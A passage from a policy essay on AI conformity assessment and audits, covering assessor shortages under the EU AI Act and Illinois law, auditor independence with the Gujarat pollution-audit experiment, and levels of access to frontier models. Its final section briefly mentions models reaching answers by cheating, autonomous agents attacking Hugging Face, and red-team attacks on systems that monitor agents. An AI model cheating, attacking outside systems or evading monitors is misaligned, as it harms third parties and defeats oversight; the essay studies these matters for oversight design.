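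The comparison with medical devices is too pessimistic in one respect. The medical device regulations required new certificates for a huge stock of existing products, whereas Article 111 of the AI Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The first wave of applications should therefore consist of new and redesigned systems. However, the exemption rewards companies for launching early and for delaying improvements that would count as a redesign.

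### What the 2026 amendment changes

When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, legislators acknowledged that member states had been slow to set up their conformity assessment systems. The legislators made several changes to help, most of which speed up paperwork.

One change lets a testing company apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law at the same time, with one combined assessment. The product law must provide for this, however, and the amendment did not add such a procedure to the medical device regulations, so Team-NB still fears that its members will have to go through an entirely new designation. Under another change, which has no such condition, a body that works under several product laws, such as those on toys and lifts, needs only one AI Act designation to cover them all. Bodies can also reuse documents and certificates from their earlier designations.

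The interim power for existing product bodies goes further, because it lets them assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that they apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire more than six months before any manufacturer needs a certificate for AI in a product, and would help only manufacturers that want one early. But Article 43(3), which is the binding text, sets no expiry date, so a body that applied in time and is still waiting for a decision could argue that it may continue.

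The interim power does not cover biometric systems outside regulated products, and the duties for those systems begin earlier, on 2 December 2027. If there is no standard to follow and no designated body to hire by then, a company could not lawfully sell a new face-recognition system for shops, while a competitor that launched a similar one in November 2027 could go on selling it. For systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment, but many member states had not appointed that authority either.

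The new Annex XIV contains codes that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven cover regulated products and three cover biometrics: remote identification, categorisation of people, and emotion recognition. Further codes describe the technology, from expert systems and image processing to generative AI and agents. A small specialist could use the codes to obtain a narrow designation, for instance for emotion recognition from sound, without hiring experts in everything else. That might bring in some new assessors. But the total number of notified bodies will overstate how many can assess a particular system. If there were thirty bodies and only two had both of the codes needed for a generative medical assistant, its maker could choose only between those two.

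The Commission also plans guidelines on the competences assessors need and on the designation procedure, according to a document on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments. Applicants would waste less time if they knew what the authorities expected.

These measures let some existing companies sign certificates sooner and with fewer forms, but they don't add any trained assessors. The amendment does more for capacity by reducing the demand for assessments. It narrows the definition of a safety component and moves machinery to the group of products that lie largely outside the Act. Some of the machinery work will remain, because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028, and somebody will have to assess machines against them.

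### People with the right skills

Designating more companies would achieve little if they all recruited from the same few qualified people. Britain has studied this workforce more closely than most countries. The UK government estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Its roadmap lists 524 companies in one place and 161 UK-based firms in another, without explaining the difference. These figures are a poor guide to how many people could perform an independent audit, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

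The same roadmap projects that the market will grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would be about 30% a year. If output per worker stayed the same, the sector would need more than 230,000 people, so the projection depends on either very rapid hiring or extensive automation.

Firms already report trouble finding and keeping staff, and smaller firms have the most trouble. A study by the government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, of regulation and ethics, and of the sector in question. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Auditors must also judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. For example, an auditor of a hiring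 tool has to work out whether its scores disadvantage older applicants, which a statistician can do, and whether recruiters follow the scores, which a statistician may not know how to investigate.

There is no clear route into the job. Courses exist in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity, data science, privacy and internal audit, but the study found that practical training for AI auditors was scarce and expensive, so firms train people themselves. This is risky for a small firm, because an AI company can hire the auditor away afterwards. In-house training also makes quality hard to compare, because clients can't easily tell whether two firms mean the same thing by a senior AI auditor.

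In the EU, the Act's design adds to the mismatch. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in the older product law, so that law also determines what kind of body may assess it. They doubt that all of these procedures suit AI. A company that has spent decades testing pressure vessels knows more about steel than about why a neural network fails on data unlike its training data. The Act's staffing requirement is supposed to close this gap, but it can only do so if the experts are available to hire.

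### Who can assess a frontier model?

Illinois needs far fewer assessors than the EU because its audits apply only to the largest developers, but finding qualified ones is difficult. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety. A developer that first qualifies as large after the start of 2028 has 90 days to retain an auditor, which is little time if the few suitable firms are busy.

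In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of the AI assurance company AIQA Global, consider who could carry out the audits. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against stated controls, which is the form of audit the law requires. They can hire technical people, but they still have to work that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards. Specialist evaluation labs have the technical depth, but they usually test models rather than give opinions on whether a company has complied with a law. Many also have research relationships with the developers.

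The Malackowskis say that the act forbids exactly this arrangement. That seems too strong, because by their own account the act bars an auditor that shares a financial interest with the developer, and a lab can collaborate on research without payment. METR, for example, took no payment for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Still, a paid research contract might well disqualify a lab, and with so few labs, each disqualification matters. The Malackowskis are right that the act sets up no licence, register or disciplinary board, though their own company would benefit if a formal profession emerged.

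An accounting firm could sign the audit and hire a lab as its technical expert, much as financial auditors already bring in actuaries or property valuers. This arrangement works only if the signing partner knows enough to notice when the expert is wrong, and it does not increase the number of experts.

How much expertise the Illinois audit needs is debatable. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* describes the expertise required as relatively modest, because the auditor only checks the developer against its own published framework. This holds for many promises, since anyone with audit training can establish whether a board committee met or whether the company published a report before a release. But a framework may also promise a rigorous test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. An auditor who cannot tell a rigorous test from a superficial one could not confirm that the company kept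 that promise.

The specialist teams are small for these tasks. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If each of the six companies in the White House accord took in a team of that size, they would need 36 specialists in total and would still have to find auditors for Illinois. The EU's entire evaluation unit also has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit has to use the power the Commission gained in August 2026 to demand access to frontier models. Public agencies and private assessors recruit people with the same background, so when one hires a specialist, it can leave a vacancy at another.

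Traditional certifiers want to enter the field. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with the research venture TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier models and for developing the skills to perform them. The second demand suggests that the certifiers do not think those skills are in place yet.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, but they must start searching early. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

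Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, since a promise that nobody can keep would drive companies away from a voluntary code. But the developer runs the search and decides who counts as qualified, so it can offer a short testing period or unattractive terms and then report that no suitable evaluator came forward. Four weeks is also very little time for a small nonprofit to free up staff who are busy with another company's model. The duty to consider the added uncertainty is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and a developer that is ready to launch can easily conclude that its own tests were good enough. The exception would be safer if companies had to publish the terms they offered and the names of the evaluators who declined.

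### An illustrative calculation

A queue can form quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose providers submit 2,000 files, each file takes 60 assessor-days, and each assessor has 180 days a year to work on files after holidays, training and administration. The files would take 120,000 assessor-days, or about 667 assessor-years, so 200 assessors would need about 3.3 years to finish them.

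In the next table, only the number of days per file varies. The last column gives the number of assessors needed to finish in 18 months, roughly the time between when Team-NB expects designation to start and the August 2028 date.

| Assessor-days per file | Assessor-years for 2,000 files | Time with 200 assessors | Assessors needed to finish in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 333 | 1.7 years | about 220 |
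| 60 | 667 | 3.3 years | about 440 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 5 years | about 670 |

Even at 30 days per file, 200 assessors would narrowly miss the deadline. This assumes that they all start on the first day, can assess every kind of system and never wait for a provider to answer a question. In practice, the authorities would still be designating the assessors' employers for much of the 18 months.

The calculation also leaves out new files. At 60 days per file, 200 assessors can complete 600 files a year. If providers submit 500 new files a year, the backlog shrinks by 100 a year. If they submit 700, it grows for as long as these rates hold, and postponing the deadline does not help. Substantial modifications count as new work here, so the result depends heavily on how often providers make them.

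### Can the gap be closed?

Phasing in the duties gives assessors time to prepare. NYU Stern argues that in Illinois, developers and auditors have until 2028 to get ready, and that the law should encourage more people to learn frontier auditing. This is plausible, since few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The medical device case supports the argument only partly, because the law did eventually bring the number of bodies back to about 50, but this took more than seven years from its adoption. And the first postponement of the AI Act came after a period in which most states had not chosen an authority. Later deadlines would help more if they came with intermediate ones, such as a date by which each state must have decided its first application. The EU could also call in systems in batches, starting with the most dangerous, so that 2,000 files do not arrive together.

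Limiting outside assessment to the riskiest systems shortens the queue immediately. In the example, halving the number of files has the same effect as doubling the number of assessors. The EU already does much of this by leaving seven of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III to self-assessment. But its selection only loosely follows the risk of the AI. For products, it relies on older product laws, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that this neglects risks specific to AI. A product that was harmless before it contained AI may therefore avoid outside assessment, while scarce assessors spend time on one that was always dangerous for mechanical reasons.

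There is also pressure to cut independent checks further. The TÜV-Verband criticises a planned reform of the medical device rules, arguing that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell those checks, so its objection is unsurprising. But a shortage of assessors is a poor reason to exempt a device that can kill someone when it fails, since a wait for assessment at least leaves the requirement in place.

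Training is the only one of these remedies that adds people who can exercise judgement, and it is slow. Britain's planned professional certification may begin with auditors, because their work is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for a field that had the same problem. The plan is sensible, but it will not produce many certified auditors by 2028. In the meantime, assessors could recruit from cybersecurity and internal audit and teach recruits the rest on the job. Governments could also pay for some of the training, so that small firms worry less about losing their investment when a developer hires the people they trained. Assessing frontier models requires so few people that a few well-funded fellowships might make a noticeable difference.

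AI tools could reduce the days per file. Notified bodies already use AI in some of their work, and RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* covers a conference where a panel discussed this. AI is most promising for tedious tasks, such as comparing a technical file with the list of required contents, finding places where two documents disagree, and rerunning a provider's tests. Doing this before submission would also deal with the incomplete applications that Team-NB complains about. Cutting the time per file from 60 days to 30 in the example would save 333 assessor-years, more than any plausible training programme could supply by 2028.

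These savings are less certain than they look. The assessor remains responsible for the conclusion and still needs staff who can tell when the tool is wrong. If many bodies use the same tool, they may all miss the same defect. If an assessor relies on a developer's model to audit that developer, a flaw in the model could also affect both the audit and what is being audited. Providers can use the same technology to build more systems, revise them more often and write much longer technical files, all of which would add to the assessors' work.

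## Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

An assessor paid by a company can still judge it honestly, but this is much harder when the company also chose the assessor and will decide whether to rehire it. Most AI assurance works this way. The best evidence for an alternative comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India, where auditors reported far more truthfully once factories no longer chose or paid them. Current AI rules ban some of the more obvious conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake in the client, but mostly let the company choose its assessor.

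### Why the client's choice matters

Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from an AI developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an honest, harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it would cost the firm $2 million in expected profit. Somebody might later expose a softened report, but if the firm puts the chance of that at 5%, exposure would have to cost it more than $40 million to make honesty more profitable. The fee in this example is the same whatever the report says, and nobody offers a bribe. Brundage and colleagues think that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because the assessor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

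Standards can also slip when every assessor is honest. Assessors sincerely differ in how much evidence they demand before they call a safeguard adequate. If developers tend to hire the less demanding ones, those firms grow, train more people and come to define normal practice. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that frontier developers largely control what outsiders assess and how much time they get, as well as who does the work. (All four writers are affiliated with organisations in the business of evaluating AI, which would gain from a law that guaranteed funding for it.)

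The usual reply is that an assessor will protect its reputation because it has only its credibility to sell. Reputation can discipline an assessor, especially when a few well-known assessors work under close public scrutiny, but only if outsiders eventually learn whether its assessments were right. A rating agency that praises a bad bond looks foolish when the borrower defaults. An assessor that wrongly calls a 2% risk of catastrophe negligible will probably never be found out, because there is a 98% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

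### Conflicts other than the audit fee

An assessor that also sells consulting to its client may end up checking its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then issues a favorable report on them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and competes with less formal evaluators, but the concern is standard in auditing. An assessor that also consults has more to lose by angering a client, since the client can cancel both contracts.

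Shareholdings are a particular problem in AI because so many experts used to work for developers. Brundage and colleagues report that many hold equity in frontier companies, and former employees of a private company can find it hard to sell their shares quickly. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose theirs. This would not remove indirect stakes, such as units in an index fund that owns part of a listed developer.

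An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Developers decide who may test an unreleased model, and an evaluation nonprofit that loses this access loses much of its reason to exist. Free computing credits create a similar dependence if the nonprofit could not afford to run its experiments without them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who investigate models uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal "safe harbour" for evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an assessor dependent on a developer can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but it doesn't show how often others choose not to.

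Dependence on a single client is hard to avoid in a market this small. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is a common warning sign. An assessor would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Even if an assessor that worked only for signatories audited all six, and they paid equal fees, each would provide almost 17% of its fees, which exceeds both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that firms could reduce their dependence by taking on other kinds of client.

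Individual evaluators can also have personal ties to a developer. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and one who left a developer last year may be reviewing decisions made by friends. Cooling-off periods deal with job moves in both directions, but no rule can do much about shared social circles. Many people in AI safety have studied or worked together, or have come to hold the same views about which risks matter. Embedded assessors are the most exposed because they work every day alongside the staff whose judgement they are supposed to question. It would be sensible to have their conclusions reviewed by someone who has never worked on the developer's premises.

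### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. The factories hired and paid the auditors. The system had serious safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

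By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably reporting some readings they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a treatment group and left the others under the old rules. The treatment changed four things:

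- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not which readings they would cover.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

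To find out what was happening under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of readings broke the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

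The treatment cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though treated auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at treated plants than at control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, translates this into a 28% reduction. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they saw good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most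 of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but many stayed above the limit because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. Honest audits changed what factories did where a bad report was likely to have consequences. This is discouraging for the White House accord, since the government has announced no penalty for a developer whose auditor finds that its controls don't work.

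### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The bonus may have had an effect, because reported pollution in the treatment group jumped exactly when it began, at the start of the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Paying auditors from a pool would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient one, as would random assignment if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. Without backchecks, auditors might have kept the higher pay without doing better audits.

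The backchecks are the hardest part to copy. Competent teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but teams that test whether a model would deceive its users may design different tests and disagree for legitimate reasons. The developer may also have changed the model before the second team arrives. A repeat check could still work for narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported and whether the scores match the logs, but the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first team tested.

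Random assignment is also easier when there are many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine task. A frontier developer's auditor must first learn how the company trains models and makes decisions, which could take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to learn the client's business. That seems right for AI, though a longer assignment gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friends.

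These are reasons to adapt the design, but the basic incentive is the same in both fields. In 2013 the researchers believed that it existed in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Gujarat has since become an exception. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. The factories pay a fixed price for the audit. This matters for AI policy because it shows that random assignment can continue as an ordinary government programme after the research funding ends.

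### Enron and the credit ratings

The evidence from finance is less rigorous, but the failures were much larger. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's true condition. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created a board to oversee auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not, and American companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

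Credit ratings show how shopping for an assessor can distort assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on ratings that badly understated the risk of subprime mortgages. Bad forecasts of house prices could explain some of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that points to the payment model. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The gap was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

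### What the rules on independence cover

Article 31 of the EU AI Act has the most developed rules on independence. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. The body must have documented procedures to protect its impartiality.

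The Act requires slightly less of bodies that already assess products under other laws if they assess AI before being designated under the Act. Authorities must have checked these bodies against the Act's rules on independence, consultancy and competence, but Article 43(3) does not require a check against the rule on impartiality procedures. The European Union kept this omission when it amended the article in 2026. The gap is probably small, because product laws usually have their own impartiality rules.

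Article 31 does not stop a provider from choosing a notified body for its leniency and returning to it for every product. Other parts of the Act make shopping around a little harder by catching providers that fail with one body and then try another. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body, and a body that refuses to approve a quality management system must inform the others. But a provider can still ask around beforehand and apply to the most lenient body first.

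Illinois uses shorter, more specific prohibitions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to SB 315, explains that a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but payment may not depend on the results. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe how the auditor manages conflicts. The lead auditor must sign it, which makes it harder for a firm to use its reputation to hide a weak audit.

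An auditor's independence depends largely on what counts as a "financial interest". Shares and loans clearly count. The audit fee cannot, or nobody could perform an audit. A large consulting contract or a gift of computing credits is less clear. Accenture has made a large joint investment with Anthropic in embedded evaluation, so it is difficult to see how it could sign Anthropic's Illinois audit as a disinterested outsider. The audit report must also recommend improvements, so if the developer adopts them and hires the same firm the next year, the auditor will be judging its own advice.

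The White House accord calls for an "independent" auditor or evaluator, but Desai points out that it does not define independence, specify who qualifies or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could apparently keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, which would benefit an accredited firm like Schellman. The criticism is still correct, and it is urgent because the year-end deadline for hiring auditors may well pass before any shared rules on conflicts exist.

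| | EU AI Act, Article 31 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | The notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | No financial interest in either direction | Undefined |
| Consulting | Barred where it could compromise independence | Depends on what counts as a financial interest | Undefined |
| Fee tied to the result | No separate clause, but incompatible with impartiality | Banned | Undefined |
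| Disclosure of conflicts | Documented internal procedures | In the audit report | Undefined |
| Who chooses the assessor | Normally the provider | The developer | The company |
| Limit on repeat business | None | None listed by Latham & Watkins | None |

The last two rows matter most for the problem corrected in Gujarat. An assessor could satisfy every clause in the first four rows and still know that it might lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report.

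The voluntary rules that assessors have written for themselves have a similar gap. AEF-1, a standard from a forum of evaluation organisations, requires assessors to disclose financial dependence and says that their payment should not depend on the result. This helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't protect an assessor from losing the client's future business.

Some American states want to judge independence before anyone hires the assessor. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, though it does not require developers to use designated assessors. This approach is limited because most conflicts of interest involve a particular client. An assessor may be independent of the AI industry in general and still get a third of its revenue from one developer.

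### Changing who pays and who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed remedy, a compulsory fund like the Gujarat pool. Developers would pay fees based on the size and complexity of the work. A fund administrator governed by neither developers nor assessors would choose a qualified assessor for each job and pay it in stages. A developer could object to an assessor for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developer nor the original assessor could block its use.

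Their American precedents support only parts of this scheme. Listed companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fee funds the supervisor of auditors, and the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, but a public agency carries out those reviews. The Gujarat experiment is a better precedent for a pool that pays private assessors, although the researchers raised the pool's money and the experiment lasted only two years.

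A pool would also create a new dependence, because every assessor would have the same customer. An administrator who disliked controversy, or wanted to look tough, could favour assessors with the same inclination. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with published selection rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and rotation among qualified assessors. They also say assessors should not earn more for finding more failures. The Gujarat bonus avoided that incentive by rewarding agreement with a second measurement, but few AI assessments have one.

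Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They consider levies, payment by business users and payment by insurers, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Having insurers pay is attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer only cares about losses it would have to cover, and it may exclude the worst catastrophes from its policies. In January 2026 the group called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. As the year ends, six developers have instead promised to hire their own auditors.

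Having a regulator choose the assessor may do more for its independence than changing how it is paid. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the regulator appoints the reviewer, anyone who wants more of this work has to impress the regulator.

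Article 75(1e) of the amended AI Act applies this idea to the few systems that need a third-party assessment and fall under the AI Office. For these systems, the notified body works for the Commission, although the provider pays it directly. The provider no longer has formal control over who the assessor is or whether it is hired again, which is an improvement on the normal procedure. Direct payment is a weakness mainly if the provider can bargain over the price, delay payment or hint at other work. A published fee schedule and payment in advance would prevent most of these problems. The article has no equivalent of the Gujarat backchecks.

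Rotation is easier to introduce than a fund, because the company still chooses its assessor and only has to change assessors every few years. It limits how much any one client is worth to an assessor, and it lets a new assessor find what the last one missed. But rotation looks weak on its own. In Gujarat, auditors were inventing readings while a three-year limit was in force. An auditor that expects to lose one client still needs others, and they may also prefer a lenient auditor. In frontier AI, rotation would also lose the assessor's hard-won knowledge of the company. Changing the lead auditor while keeping the firm would be less disruptive, but the firm would still have a financial interest in the client.

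A ban on consulting is the simplest of these measures and worth having whatever else a government does. It should allow an assessor that finds a security hole to explain how to close it, but not to design the repair or take a paid contract to supervise it. The ban removes one reason to please the client, but the assessor still depends on the client for the audit fee.

Public assessors don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, but they answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, supposedly an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if such a request changes no test results, it makes it harder for outsiders to believe that a model passed or failed for technical reasons alone. A government may also be a large customer of the company it is assessing,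 or want that company to beat foreign rivals. A public body would be better protected from these pressures if it had a fixed budget, leaders who are hard to dismiss and a duty to publish its methods.

### Would strict rules exclude the few competent people?

One objection to strict independence rules is that they would leave too few qualified people to assess frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier models. Excluding those with shares in a developer, recent jobs at one or research contracts with one might leave nobody who can tell a good test from a bad one, and an independent auditor who doesn't understand the model is easy to mislead. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois rules on competence and independence to shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term.

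The objection is strongest against rules that treat everyone on an audit alike. An audit team needs a leader with no stake in the outcome, but it can take advice from people who do have a stake. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a developer could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical question, as long as the report discloses this and somebody else leads the audit. The subcontractor could still end up doing the real work while the leader leads only in name. Requiring the leader to sign the findings helps prevent this, and so would a short statement of which conclusions relied on the conflicted expert.

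Scarcity is a much weaker argument for letting companies choose their assessors. Having a regulator assign them doesn't disqualify anyone. It only changes who chooses. A regulator with five suitable firms on its list can give each developer one that has no serious conflict with it, whereas five developers choosing freely might all pick the same agreeable firm. Scarcity can even give an assessor more leverage where the audit is compulsory. If an Illinois developer has only two eligible auditors, it can't easily dismiss one for being strict. Under a voluntary arrangement such as the accord, a developer can threaten to go without an assessment altogether.

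The size of the field also depends on the rules. Soder and Oueslati argued that the EU should require outside assessments by default, partly because new evaluation organisations would then know they had a market. Independence rules could have a similar effect if governments announced them early, since a new firm might avoid consulting work and developer funding to qualify. Exemptions for scarce experts are reasonable for the first few years if they cover a named person and task, appear in the published report and expire on a fixed date. An open-ended exemption would remove the reason to train replacements.

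## What must an assessor be allowed to see and publish?

An assessor must be able to see enough to test a claim and publish enough for others to judge the result. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but checking whether a developer notices when its own AI agents misbehave requires access from inside the company. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see far more than before, but both kept the right to remove evidence from the published reports, and no law requires either company to keep providing this access.

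### Six levels of access

The minimum access an assessor can have is the public interface, meaning the chat window or API that customers use. This is enough for questions about the product as sold, such as whether it answers worse in Polish than in English. But if a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the assessor can't tell whether the model is unable to explain it or a safeguard blocked the answer.

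Testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed shows an assessor the worst the model could do for someone who got past them. To learn how hard the safeguards are to get past, the assessor also has to attack the ordinary version. Neither test shows why the model behaves as it does.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw text may reveal that a model reached the right answer by cheating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Logs of how a company's own staff and agents use its models provide evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work. However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, and logs leave out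 anything the company didn't record.

An assessor with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can examine what happens inside the model or retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, can help show when an unwanted behavior first appeared, and the training data may show whether the developer accidentally rewarded it. An assessor cannot tell from any of these whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring system's alerts.

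An assessor needs internal documents, such as incident records, safety analyses and staff surveys, to check the reasoning behind a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use that had a small sample and coarse questions, and so provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer who had seen only the conclusion could not have made that criticism. But documents record only what people chose to write down, and a company that expects a review may be more guarded in what it writes.

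Interviews with staff can fill some of these gaps. An engineer may mention an alarm that everyone ignores, which an assessor would not have known to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes this point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They tell you what you're missing." Interviews are weaker evidence for exact facts because people misremember, and staff speak cautiously if their employer chose them for the interview or is listening.

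An assessor does not always need every level of access. METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up relied on data, documents and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. That matters less when studying the pace of research than when testing whether a model is deceptive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify them. This is a sensible way to decide on access, because a developer that makes a claim can then be expected to give the assessor access to whatever would prove it wrong.

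The timing of an assessor's access also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo does embedded work and would gain from more of it, but short projects inside companies support its argument. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which one or two outsiders attacked the systems that monitor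 the company's own agents. Both uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

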